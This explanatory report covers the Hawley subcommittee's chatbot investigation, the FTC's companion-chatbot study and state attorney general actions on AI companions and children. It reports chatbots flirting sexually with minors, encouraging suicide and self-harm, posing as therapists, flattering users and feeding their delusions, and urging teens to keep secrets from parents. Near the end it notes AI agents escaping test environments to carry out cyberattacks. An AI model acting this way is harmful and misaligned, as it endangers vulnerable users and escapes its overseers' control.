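# The Hawley subcommittee's AI chatbot investigation, the FTC inquiry and state action on AI companions

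## What the Hawley subcommittee investigated and what it could demand

An AI companion, or companion chatbot, is a chatbot that simulates a friend, partner or confidant. Some products are built mainly for this, such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters or imitations of celebrities. General-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Meta AI can also become companions when a user keeps confiding in them. *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025) cites figures from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, showing that 72% of teens had used an AI companion at least once and roughly one in three relied on them for social interaction or relationships.

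In the second half of 2025, a US Senate subcommittee, a group of state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the California legislature all addressed the risks that AI chatbots pose to children.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2025 | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of Meta |
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies |
| 11 September 2025 | The FTC orders seven companies to answer questions |
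| 16 September 2025 | The subcommittee holds its chatbot hearing |
| 18 September 2025 | Hawley sends document requests to five companies |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators introduce the GUARD Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
| 30 April 2026 | The Senate Judiciary Committee approves the GUARD Act |
| 17 November 2026 | The subcommittee holds its Roblox hearing |

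The Senate investigation began after Reuters described a leaked internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", on 14 August 2025. Global News republished the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which chatbot behaviors Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products, including the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

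Under these standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". It could not describe a child under 13 in terms that indicated the child was sexually desirable. That limit suggests that somebody at Meta had thought about where to draw the line. The company had a written rule, with an age threshold and a list of people who had approved it, so a chatbot's flirting with a child could be permitted behavior rather than a malfunction. Investigators can request the records that such a rule leaves.

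Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. It removed the examples after Reuters began asking questions. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and conceded that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. The company declined to hand over the revised document.

### The letter to Meta

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. The day after the Reuters story, Hawley (2025) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to announce an investigation. He wanted to know if the company's AI products made it easier to exploit or deceive children, or to harm them in other criminal ways, and if Meta had given the public or regulators a false picture of its safeguards. Hawley gave the company until 19 September to produce five categories of material:

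1. Every draft, redline and final version of the standards, with regional variants and the policies that came before and after.
2. A list of the products the standards governed, the enforcement playbooks and filter specifications behind them, and all controls for minors, including what Meta does when it does not know a user's age.
3. Safety reviews, incident logs and red-team reports (accounts of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that mention minors, sexual role-play, in-person meetings, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation, plus whatever senior leadership saw on these risks.
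4. All drafts, talking points and statements to users, advertisers, app stores, the FTC, Congress or other authorities about minors' safety and the limits on medical advice.
5. Documents showing who decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, when, and why.

He also told Meta to preserve all of this immediately, including text messages and any personal devices that staff used for work. The mention of in-person meetings was topical because, as Dawn noted, the press had just reported that a retired man had died on his way to New York after a Meta chatbot invited him there. Meta declined to comment on the letter.

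The fourth category made Meta's statements to the FTC part of the Senate investigation from the first day. Hawley wanted drafts as well as finished statements so that senators could compare what Meta's staff knew about its chatbots with what the company told the FTC. Less than four weeks later, the FTC sent its own questions to Meta and six other companies in compulsory 6(b) orders.

### The hearing and the wider requests

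The subcommittee held a hearing on 16 September, which Lima-Strong (2025) described in *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’* as lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. Hawley had asked Zuckerberg to attend or send someone, and had invited other companies, but none of them came.

At this point the investigation covered only Meta, but none of the three parents who testified had a case against Meta. *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, contains their full sworn accounts. A Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe, said her teenage son began to harm himself after months on Character.AI and was now in residential treatment. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after a long attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Matthew Raine's son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT, died at 16. By his father's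 count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in about six months, six times as often as Adam did.

All three were suing the companies, so these are plaintiffs' accounts, and no witness contested them because the companies were absent. Their testimony gave the subcommittee a sense of how much evidence families could not get. Garcia said Character.AI was treating her son's last messages as a confidential trade secret. Doe said the company had forced her family into arbitration (a private proceeding in place of a court case) under a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. When a senator asked what Congress could do, Garcia suggested making the companies release their research.

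Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media gave the evidence on Meta. His group and Stanford Medicine had tested chatbots using accounts that posed as teenagers. He said that even when testers plainly referred to suicide, Meta AI offered appropriate help in only about one conversation in five. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association told senators that his organization had already complained to the FTC about chatbots that present themselves as qualified therapists.

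Two days later Hawley widened the investigation from one company to five. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) lists them as Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. Hawley (2025) wrote in the letter that more than seventy percent of American children "are now using AI chatbots". The Common Sense Media figure is similar in size but much narrower, because it counts teenagers who had tried a companion at least once. The companies had until 17 October to answer an annex of fourteen items in four groups.

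The first group of requests concerned internal research. Hawley asked each company for every safety test or risk assessment on children and teens, with dates and results, and asked whether anyone had suppressed, delayed or discontinued such work. He also asked for the names of outside researchers, advocacy groups and regulators who had warned the company, and how it had responded to each.

The second dealt with design. Companies were to identify the features they use to increase engagement or time on the platform, explain how they weighed those features against risks to children, and describe every way in which their chatbots simulate relationships, give emotional validation or foster dependency. This part of the annex bears most directly on AI companions.

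Under incidents and harms, Hawley asked for all instances in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to block, content on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or sexual interactions with minors. In the same group of requests, he asked for total users and users under 18 on each type of plan, and for average hours of use, split between daytime and the hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. He also asked how many users had registered with a birth date that made them under 13, then changed it within an hour to one that made them over 13. This request refers to users "in the State", though the letter names no state, so the drafters may have borrowed it from a state investigation. The fourth group had only one item, a request for all documents related to the other thirteen.

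Hawley's requests about contact with regulators narrowed between August and September, which matters for the FTC. In August he asked what Meta had told regulators. In the September annex he asked each of the five companies which regulators had warned it about harm to children and how it had responded. Hawley also offered to negotiate confidentiality agreements for proprietary material, so a company could cooperate fully without its documents becoming public.

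### What the letters could compel

A document request is a letter from a congressional chair asking for records, and a company that misses the deadline has broken no law. Congress has to issue a subpoena to make the request binding, and a subcommittee chair on the Judiciary Committee cannot do that alone.

Rule IX of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* gives subpoena power to the chair of the full committee, who may use it only with the agreement of the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) or after a committee vote. The rule covers both witnesses and records, and it applies to subcommittee hearings. Hawley would have needed the same approvals to force Zuckerberg to testify as to obtain Meta's drafts. Senate committees usually work this way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress' Subpoena and Oversight Changes Merit Businesses' Review*. House chairs have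 often had more freedom. Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate* notes that in the previous Congress most of them could issue subpoenas on their own after notifying the ranking member.

In this case, though, the required minority consent looks like it would have been easy to get. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, was the ranking member of both the full committee and Hawley's subcommittee. At the September hearing, he said that he and Hawley were working on the issue together. Another Republican member, Marsha Blackburn, said at the same hearing that "maybe we'll subpoena" Meta's leadership. The full committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, would also have had to agree, and he had his own quarrels with Meta.

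Enforcement is a harder problem. In November 2023 Durbin, then the chairman, pushed through a party-line vote to authorize subpoenas for the Republican donor Harlan Crow and the conservative activist Leonard Leo. Groves and Sherman reported that he acknowledged enforcing them might take 60 votes in the full Senate. It would probably be easier to get 60 votes for a subpoena about chatbots and children than for one about Supreme Court justices and their friends, but this has not been tested.

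### What the companies produced, and what they changed

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a subpoena to any of the five companies in this investigation. The subcommittee has not published a report on chatbots or any company's answers to the annex. The printed record of the September hearing, published in 2026, contains written answers from the five witnesses and three statements that Hawley submitted, but its table of contents lists nothing from any company.

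One account does describe a partial response. *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns* (Werner, 2025) said in a November 2025 update that Meta had turned over some material on risk assessments, chatbot safety reviews and its communications with regulators, but had missed the deadline for full compliance, and that Hawley had raised the possibility of subpoenas. No official document confirms this account, which appears on the blog of BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits, without a link to any letter or statement. If confirmed, it would be the most important fact about the investigation. Hawley was still publicly pressing for testimony three days before the October deadline, when *Meta’s Zuckerberg Must Explain App Changes, Senator Hawley Says* (Clifford, 2025) quoted him as saying that Zuckerberg "should come to Capitol Hill".

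In March 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) told Zuckerberg that Meta had failed "to fully and completely answer" their oversight requests, but neither of Hawley's chatbot letters was among the five requests they listed. Those five letters, from April and September 2025, covered subjects such as whistleblowers, targeted advertising and Meta's virtual-reality platform. The chatbot letters were most likely left out because Hawley sent them in his own name, whereas Grassley had written or co-signed all five of the others. The omission is therefore weak evidence that Meta had satisfied Hawley on chatbots, and no evidence that it had refused.

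The March letter better shows what happens when a company doesn't fully answer a request. Grassley's oldest request was by then eleven months old. The three chairs responded with a new letter, a new deadline and a list of document titles that whistleblowers had given them, but did not issue a subpoena.

Meta changed its products during these months, but the timing suggests that the Senate deserves little of the credit. The company removed the passages on romantic role-play after Reuters asked about them, before Hawley wrote his letter. In late August, according to Werner, it announced new training to stop its chatbots from engaging teenagers on self-harm, sexual content or eating disorders. By then Hawley and the attorneys general had both written, and Meta had received a lot of bad press. Summaries from the period, such as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, treat the new rules at both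 companies as a response to criticism in general. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post on teen safety on the morning of the hearing, and Hawley held up a copy and mocked the coincidence.

It is unclear whether the changes worked. Torney told the subcommittee that Meta AI was still giving his researchers dangerous material on self-harm and eating disorders the night before he testified, about two weeks after Meta's announcement. If Meta had fully answered a document request, the senators could have checked his result against the company's own tests.

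### From chatbots to Roblox

The investigation contributed to legislation. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The full committee approved it unanimously in April 2026 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

In September 2026 Hawley also wrote to OpenAI, giving it until 1 October to answer 16 questions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that inquiry, which concerns the company's testing practices rather than children. The following month he and Blumenthal wrote to Google asking it to explain its research on AI risks in schools, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks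 in Schools* (Keith, 2026).

The subcommittee's next big hearing on children online, on 17 November 2026, was about adults who groom children on the gaming platform Roblox, not about AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Roblox and Online Gaming* (2026) lists four witnesses: two survivors, a lawyer from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University. As in 2025, no company representative was on the list.

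Arbitration, which Jane Doe had complained of in 2025, was an issue in both the chatbot hearing and the Roblox hearing. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *Survivors of sexual abuse told lawmakers about their experiences on Roblox* that Roblox had blocked lawsuits with an arbitration clause that children accept. The day before the Roblox hearing, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill that would let families go to court even if they had agreed to private arbitration in a company's terms of service (CBS News, *Hawley, Durbin introduce Roblox safety bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing*, 2026). On its face, the bill would help a family in Doe's position as much as one suing Roblox.

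Gilles told the senators that a 2022 law against forced arbitration in sexual assault cases has gaps, and that Roblox interprets it as covering only completed physical assaults. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, also reported the company's reply. Roblox said it requires age checks for chat and puts users under 16 in accounts with protective defaults, and that its legal position on arbitration does not reflect its safety record.

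A separate Hawley-Durbin bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. In November its sponsors included it in a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defense bill, and Durbin urged Congress to pass that bill before the session ended. Durbin retires in January 2027, and after that any subpoena under the present rule would need the new ranking member's agreement or a committee vote.

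## The FTC's compulsory study of companion chatbots

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could order the companies to answer, while Hawley could only ask them for records. On 10 September 2025 its commissioners adopted a resolution to study AI companions, and the next day the FTC announced that they had voted 3-0 to send orders to seven companies. No Democrat took part in the vote. President Trump had removed the two Democratic commissioners earlier that year, as Tech Policy Press noted in *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children*.

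### How a 6(b) order works

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act allows the Commission to make a company file a "special report", which consists of written answers to set questions, with supporting documents. The FTC does not have to suspect the company of anything. In an enforcement case, it would have to allege and prove that a particular company broke a particular law, and the company might have to pay a penalty or change its product. A 6(b) study normally ends in a published report about an industry.

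An FTC study can still lead to an enforcement case. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, wrote that the chatbot study had no specific law enforcement purpose, but that if later inquiries showed lawbreaking, the Commission "should not hesitate to act". The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* also authorized staff to use all of the agency's compulsory powers, including those it uses to build cases.

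Each company had 45 days from delivery to respond, so the answers were due in late October, about ten days after Hawley's deadline. A company official had to swear to them. Both the date and the scope were negotiable in practice. In the cover letter, Tabor (2025), the Commission's secretary, asked each company for a call by 25 September to discuss timing and format, and the order encouraged companies to propose narrower questions.

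The order warns of penalties for late or false reports but doesn't give the amounts, which are in section 10 of the FTC Act. A company still in default 30 days after a notice owes $100 for each further day, adjusted for inflation. Meta could easily afford that. A court order is the more serious threat. Under section 9, the Justice Department can, at the FTC's request, ask a federal judge to order compliance, and a company that defied the judge would be in contempt of court. Anyone who willfully makes a false statement in a special report can go to prison for up to three years.

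### What the FTC asked

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines an AI companion as any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. Because the definition depends on what a program can do rather than how it is marketed, it covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. It also lists educational advice, so it might include a homework tutor. Such a broad definition does little harm in a study, but a statute that used it would apply to nearly every chatbot on the market.

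The order has 23 numbered questions, most of them covering the period since 1 January 2022. Several questions about money required companies to give monthly revenue and profit for each product, with revenue broken down by age group, and to say whether they had ever linked revenue to the time users spend chatting. The FTC also asked for their plans for making chats longer or more frequent, including what they had told investors.

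The FTC asked for the 100 most popular characters in each age group every year and how staff approve new ones, including those that users create. For the 25 most popular characters in each age group, companies also had to describe the hidden instructions and filters that shape what the character says. Companies had to explain how they decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations, including with minors, and supply statistics on how common these were. This question seems to have been written with Meta's leaked standards in mind.

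The questions on testing cover both before and after release. Companies had to list every safeguard they considered, explain why they rejected any, and give the job title of whoever approved each version. These may be the most revealing questions in the order, because a rejected safeguard is evidence that the company knew about the risk.

The FTC took the same approach to age limits, asking which methods of checking or estimating age a company had used or rejected, and what happens when a user mentions in conversation that they are a child. Its announcement also mentioned compliance with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act Rule, which requires services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The order covers facts that would matter in a case under that rule: how many complaints suggested that a user was under 13, what personal data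 the company takes from chats, who receives it, how long the company keeps it, and whether parents can have it deleted.

### Where the study came from

The idea for the study predates the leak of Meta's chatbot rules, although the resolution came 27 days after Reuters published them. *Protecting Children and Teens in the Attention Economy* (Holyoak, 2025), a speech at an FTC workshop on 4 June, called for a 6(b) report on chatbots that function as companions ten weeks before the Reuters story. Holyoak had said in April that the FTC should study AI chatbots because of their possible effects on children's privacy and safety, and in September 2024 she had suggested a 6(b) study of AI in general.

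Press reports about Meta did influence her, though. In the June speech she cited an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article about Meta's chatbots discussing sex with children. Jeff Horwitz wrote that article and, later, the Reuters story. Holyoak was also speaking only for herself. Most likely, her proposal was already circulating at the agency and the August news, which also included the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI, persuaded her colleagues to act on it. Hawley's letter to Meta may have helped, but none of the FTC's documents launching the study mention the Senate investigation. The resolution relies on unnamed "media reports".

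The three commissioners gave somewhat different reasons for the study. Chairman Andrew Ferguson called both protecting children online and fostering innovation top priorities. He wanted to understand what chatbots do to children while keeping the United States a "global leader" in the industry. Holyoak (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak Regarding Issuance of Section 6(b) Orders*, also began with American dominance in AI, then listed the figures she hoped to see, such as how long each age group spends with companions. She has since left the Commission.

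Meador was blunter. He opened with Adam Raine's death, which Raine's father told the Senate about five days later, and quoted Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children. He argued that chatbots are "products like any other" and that their makers must obey consumer protection law. He wanted a study first because, he admitted, nobody yet knew why the models behaved as they allegedly did.

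### The order and Hawley's annex

A week after the FTC's announcement, Hawley sent the same fourteen-item annex with *Hawley Letter to Meta* (2025) and *Hawley Letter to Snap* (2025). The FTC questioned all five companies he wrote to, including Google through its parent, Alphabet. It also questioned Elon Musk's xAI and sent a separate order to Instagram, which Meta owns.

The FTC probably sent Instagram a separate order because an order to Meta alone could have missed records that only Instagram held. Recipients were told not to gather information from separately incorporated subsidiaries unless they already had access to it. Of the smaller companies that sell little except companionship, only Character.AI was on either list. Meador's footnotes cite a report about Nomi, a companion app that told a user how to kill himself, but its maker received no order.

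| Subject | FTC order | Hawley's annex |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Monthly revenue and profit for each product | Not covered |
| Engagement | Features, plans and research aimed at more or longer chats | Features that increase engagement, and how the company weighed them against risks to children |
| Characters | Popularity, design, approval and withdrawal | Only how products simulate relationships |
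| Safety research | Tests before and after release, with rejected safeguards | Tests on children and teens, with any research that the company suppressed, delayed or dropped |
| Harmful output | Each output that the company linked to a negative effect | Each time a chatbot encouraged or failed to block listed types of content |
| Warnings | Complaints from users and concerns from staff | Warnings from researchers, advocates and regulators |
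| Time spent | Typical and heavy use by age group, with time-of-day patterns for minors | Average hours, split between day and night |
| Age checks | Every method used or considered | Users who changed an under-13 birth date within an hour |
| Personal data | Collection, storage, sharing and deletion | Not covered |

The FTC's order is much longer and more precise, and it covers the business as a whole. Besides money and personal data, it covers advertising and how companies train the underlying models, which Hawley left out. Hawley's annex is better for finding out what executives knew, because his questions about abandoned research and regulators' warnings have no direct equivalent in the FTC's order. His request on harmful output is also harder to avoid. A company could leave a bad conversation out of that part of its FTC answer if it had never linked the conversation to a negative effect,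 whereas Hawley asked for every failure to block harmful content, whether or not anyone had labeled it.

Hawley asked for all documents related to each question, while the FTC often asked only for documents "sufficient to show" the answer, which lets a company choose a few good ones. But the FTC demanded every relevant complaint, with names removed, and all documents about concerns employees had raised. The demand about employee concerns could be the most damaging part of the order for a company that had ignored its own staff.

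### Who can see the answers

The companies' answers are not public, and much of their content may never be. The FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously, and to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything the company had marked confidential. A published report might therefore show how often chatbots produce sexual content for minors without naming the companies responsible. Megan Garcia asked senators to make companies release their research, and such a report would meet only part of that request.

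Congress has better access. Under section 21(d) of the FTC Act, confidentiality does not prevent the Commission from giving material to either house or to any committee or subcommittee. If a company has marked the material confidential, the FTC must tell it about the request immediately. Hawley's subcommittee could therefore ask the FTC for sworn answers from all five companies the subcommittee wrote to, without subpoenaing any of them. It may already have done so without the public knowing, because the notice goes only to the company.

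State attorneys general can also obtain the answers. Section 6(f) allows the FTC to share confidential material with a state law enforcement agency if an agency official certifies that it will be kept confidential and used only for official law enforcement purposes. The FTC may refuse, so an attorney general who wants to be sure of getting a document still has to demand it from the company under state law. But state lawyers who had read the FTC answers would know what to ask for.

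### A report still to come

By early December 2026, almost fifteen months after issuing the orders, the FTC had published no findings from the study and announced no enforcement case based on it. The most recent news dates from June, when Ferguson spoke to the regulatory news service MLex. Miller and Swift (2026), in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, wrote that the forthcoming report would inform lawmakers and the agency's enforcement strategy, but that Ferguson had signaled a cautious approach at first.

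This is not especially slow for the FTC. The FTC (2025) published its staff report on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers about a year after ordering companies to answer, and its study of social media and video streaming services ran from December 2020 to September 2024. But chatbots change faster than social media did. The answers companies prepared in late 2025 describe models that many of them have since replaced, so a report in 2027 would partly describe outdated products.

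State legislators have not waited either, and had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose saw this as a reason to slow down, arguing that many of the bills copy measures that did not work on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. The report recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and parental controls instead. Ferguson similarly told MLex that the debate revolves around anecdotes and notorious incidents, and that lawmakers need empirical evidence.

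He has a point, and the order could supply some of that evidence. It required companies to report how many users in each age group had turned on each optional safety setting. Holyoak told the June workshop that surveys consistently show few parents using parental controls, so those numbers could undermine Ambrose's recommendation as easily as support it. Figures on how long minors spend with companions would help in judging a ban. But the case for some rules, such as one against chatbots flirting with an eight-year-old, doesn't depend on such figures. Miller and Swift also describe Ferguson's appeal to evidence as a new way to influence lawmakers when efforts to block state AI laws were faltering. The FTC has not announced when it will publish its findings, which makes waiting for them harder to defend.

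The FTC has moved faster on another AI matter. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. On 14 October the FTC sent each of the two a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before possible litigation. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar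 demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

This investigation is separate from the chatbot study. The FTC is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, and the incidents behind it have little to do with children or companionship. Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the study. OpenAI is subject to both inquiries, and some of its records on safeguards and privacy could be relevant to each. If the FTC brings a case against OpenAI over misleading safety claims, it may be hard to tell from outside which inquiry produced the evidence.

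## The state attorneys general's warning and what followed it

Seventeen days before the FTC announced its orders, 44 attorneys general sent the AI industry an open letter. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can investigate companies and sue them under the state's consumer protection law. The letter creates no legal duty, but each signatory can still sue later under existing law, without waiting for Congress or the other signatories.

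### The letter of 25 August 2025

Attorneys general from 42 states and two territories sent the letter, which the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published. Two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, led it with two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. The association acknowledged in its announcement that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action.

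The attorneys general used Meta's chatbot rules, which Reuters had revealed eleven days earlier, as their main example. They called themselves "uniformly revolted" and said AI assistants seemed to be doing things their states' criminal laws prohibit. Many of them had written to Meta in May about celebrity chatbots that exposed children to sexual content. They also cited two lawsuits, one alleging that a chatbot steered a teenager toward suicide and another alleging that a Character.AI chatbot hinted that a teenager should kill his parents. They wrote that government watchdogs had been too slow to act on social media and that they did not intend to repeat the mistake.

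The letter was much vaguer about what companies should do. The attorneys general told them to err on the side of child safety and wrote, "Don't hurt kids." They did not ask for age checks, test results or a reply by any date.

The letter has 13 addressees. Four are big technology companies (Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft), four are AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI), and five are in the companion business (Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI, Luka and Replika). Luka makes Replika, so the letter covers 12 companies. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* counted 11, leaving out Microsoft and Nomi AI. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025) lists 12, leaving out Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies. Unlike Hawley and the FTC, the attorneys general left out Snap and included Anthropic, Apple, Microsoft,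 Perplexity and three smaller companion makers (Chai, Luka and Nomi).

Replika's spokesperson told 404 Media that the company shared the attorneys general's commitment and had designed its product only for adults.

### Whether existing law applies to a chatbot

The attorneys general argued that conduct that would be unlawful for a human is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". This is hard to dispute morally, but it is legally incomplete because many crimes, usually including soliciting or grooming children, depend on what the defendant knew or intended. A prosecutor cannot charge a chatbot, so the company or someone who works there would need to have had the required knowledge or intent.

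Meta's written rules made a criminal case less far-fetched. In *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Tennessee Attorney General Skrmetti distinguished an algorithm that goes wrong, which a company can fix, from people who "adopt guidelines that affirmatively authorize grooming". Still, an employee who approved a permissive rule on role-play did not necessarily intend anyone to abuse a child. Prosecutors would have to prove that intent beyond a reasonable doubt, and the state lawsuits described below are all civil.

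Consumer protection law is easier to use. States prohibit deceptive business practices, and many also prohibit unfair ones. To prove deception, a state generally has to show that a company said or left out something important in a way likely to mislead consumers. It often does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, although in many states a court can impose penalties only for knowing or willful violations. The August letter could matter here, because a company that received it would struggle to argue that nobody had warned it.

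The false statement can come from the chatbot, for example when it tells a teenager that it is a licensed therapist, or from the company, for example when it advertises a product as safe for teenagers despite test results showing otherwise. A case based on the advertisement is easier to bring, since people wrote it and investigators can compare it with the company's records. An unfairness claim does not require a false statement, but the state would have to show that the product's design caused serious harm that users could not reasonably avoid. This is probably easier to show for children than for adults.

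### Texas and the December letter

Texas did not sign the August letter, but a week earlier, on 18 August 2025, its attorney general, Ken Paxton, had announced an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots. According to JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025), he suspected that chatbots posing as psychologists or therapists had misled children into thinking they were getting real mental health support. He was also looking at how the companies used users' data.

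This was Paxton's second investigation of Character.AI. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates the first to December 2024, when he opened inquiries into the company and 14 others under a Texas law on children's online safety and privacy. The August investigation does not seem to have led to a lawsuit, though Paxton has sued technology companies on other subjects. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes suits against Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp, and Discord within days of one another in May 2026.

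In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to the same 13 addressees about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, and about "delusional" outputs, which mislead users or feed their false beliefs. Inside Investigator, a Connecticut news site, reported that the attorneys general of Pennsylvania, Massachusetts, West Virginia and New Jersey led the effort. This time the attorneys general made specific requests, asking the companies to arrange meetings with them and commit to changes by 16 January 2026. Like the August letter, the deadline was not binding, but it let the states see which companies were cooperating.

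The December letter also extended the states' concern to adults. According to Morristown Minute, a local news outlet in New Jersey, the incidents cited in the letter included a murder-suicide involving a 56-year-old Connecticut man and his 83-year-old mother, hospitalizations for psychosis, poisonings and domestic violence. Such cases weaken defenses like Replika's in August, which relied on keeping children out.

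Two of the deaths in the letter, a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, match those of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, whose parents had testified to Hawley's subcommittee in September. Setzer's case mattered to the states even before that. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces several states' investigations of Character.AI to a 2024 wrongful death lawsuit whose allegations match his mother's. The senators and the attorneys general therefore relied on some of the same families, but no public document shows them exchanging evidence. The August letter mentions neither the subcommittee nor any federal bill.

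### From letters to lawsuits

| State | Target | Main claims | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Meta and Character.AI | Deceptive mental health services, misuse of data | Investigation opened in August 2025 |
| Kentucky | Character Technologies and its founders | Consumer protection and data privacy violations | Lawsuit filed in January 2026, company bankrupt since October |
| Pennsylvania | Character.AI | Deception by a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist | Lawsuit reported in 2026 |
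| Eight states | OpenAI | Harm to children, deception about safety | Lawsuits filed in October 2026 |
| Oregon | OpenAI | Child safety failures | Lawsuit filed in November 2026 |

Kentucky was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, who had signed both letters, filed the case on 8 January 2026, eight days before the December letter's deadline. He accused Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants.

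According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the privacy claims concern the lack of age gates, parental consent and identity checks. The privacy statute took effect only a week before the suit, so those claims can cover little past conduct, but the consumer protection claims can go back further. Kentucky is seeking changes to the company's practices and, according to Legal Reader, at least $2,000 for each violation. The total would depend mostly on how a court counts violations, for example by user or by conversation.

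Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI uses the theory that Paxton was investigating in Texas. Tech Jack Solutions' *Pennsylvania AG Sues Character.AI* summarizes a TechCrunch report that the state sued over a chatbot that allegedly impersonated a licensed psychiatrist to a minor. This account is secondhand, and its details may be wrong.

OpenAI became the states' main target later in 2026. In June it confirmed that it was cooperating with a coalition of attorneys general who had asked for information on a wide range of topics, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it in their own state courts. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that at least eight states were suing and quoted Iowa's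 attorney general accusing OpenAI of lying to Iowans. Kansas and Montana sued even though they had not signed the August 2025 letter. Oregon had not signed it either, and it sued in November, as Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026) reported.

The October lawsuits allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. Arizona added that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot. The states also say OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests ChatGPT, and they fault it for the AI agents that hacked into other companies. Combining these claims could help the states show a pattern of carelessness about safety, but a judge may question whether the hacking is relevant to the harm to teenagers. The states want financial penalties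 and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

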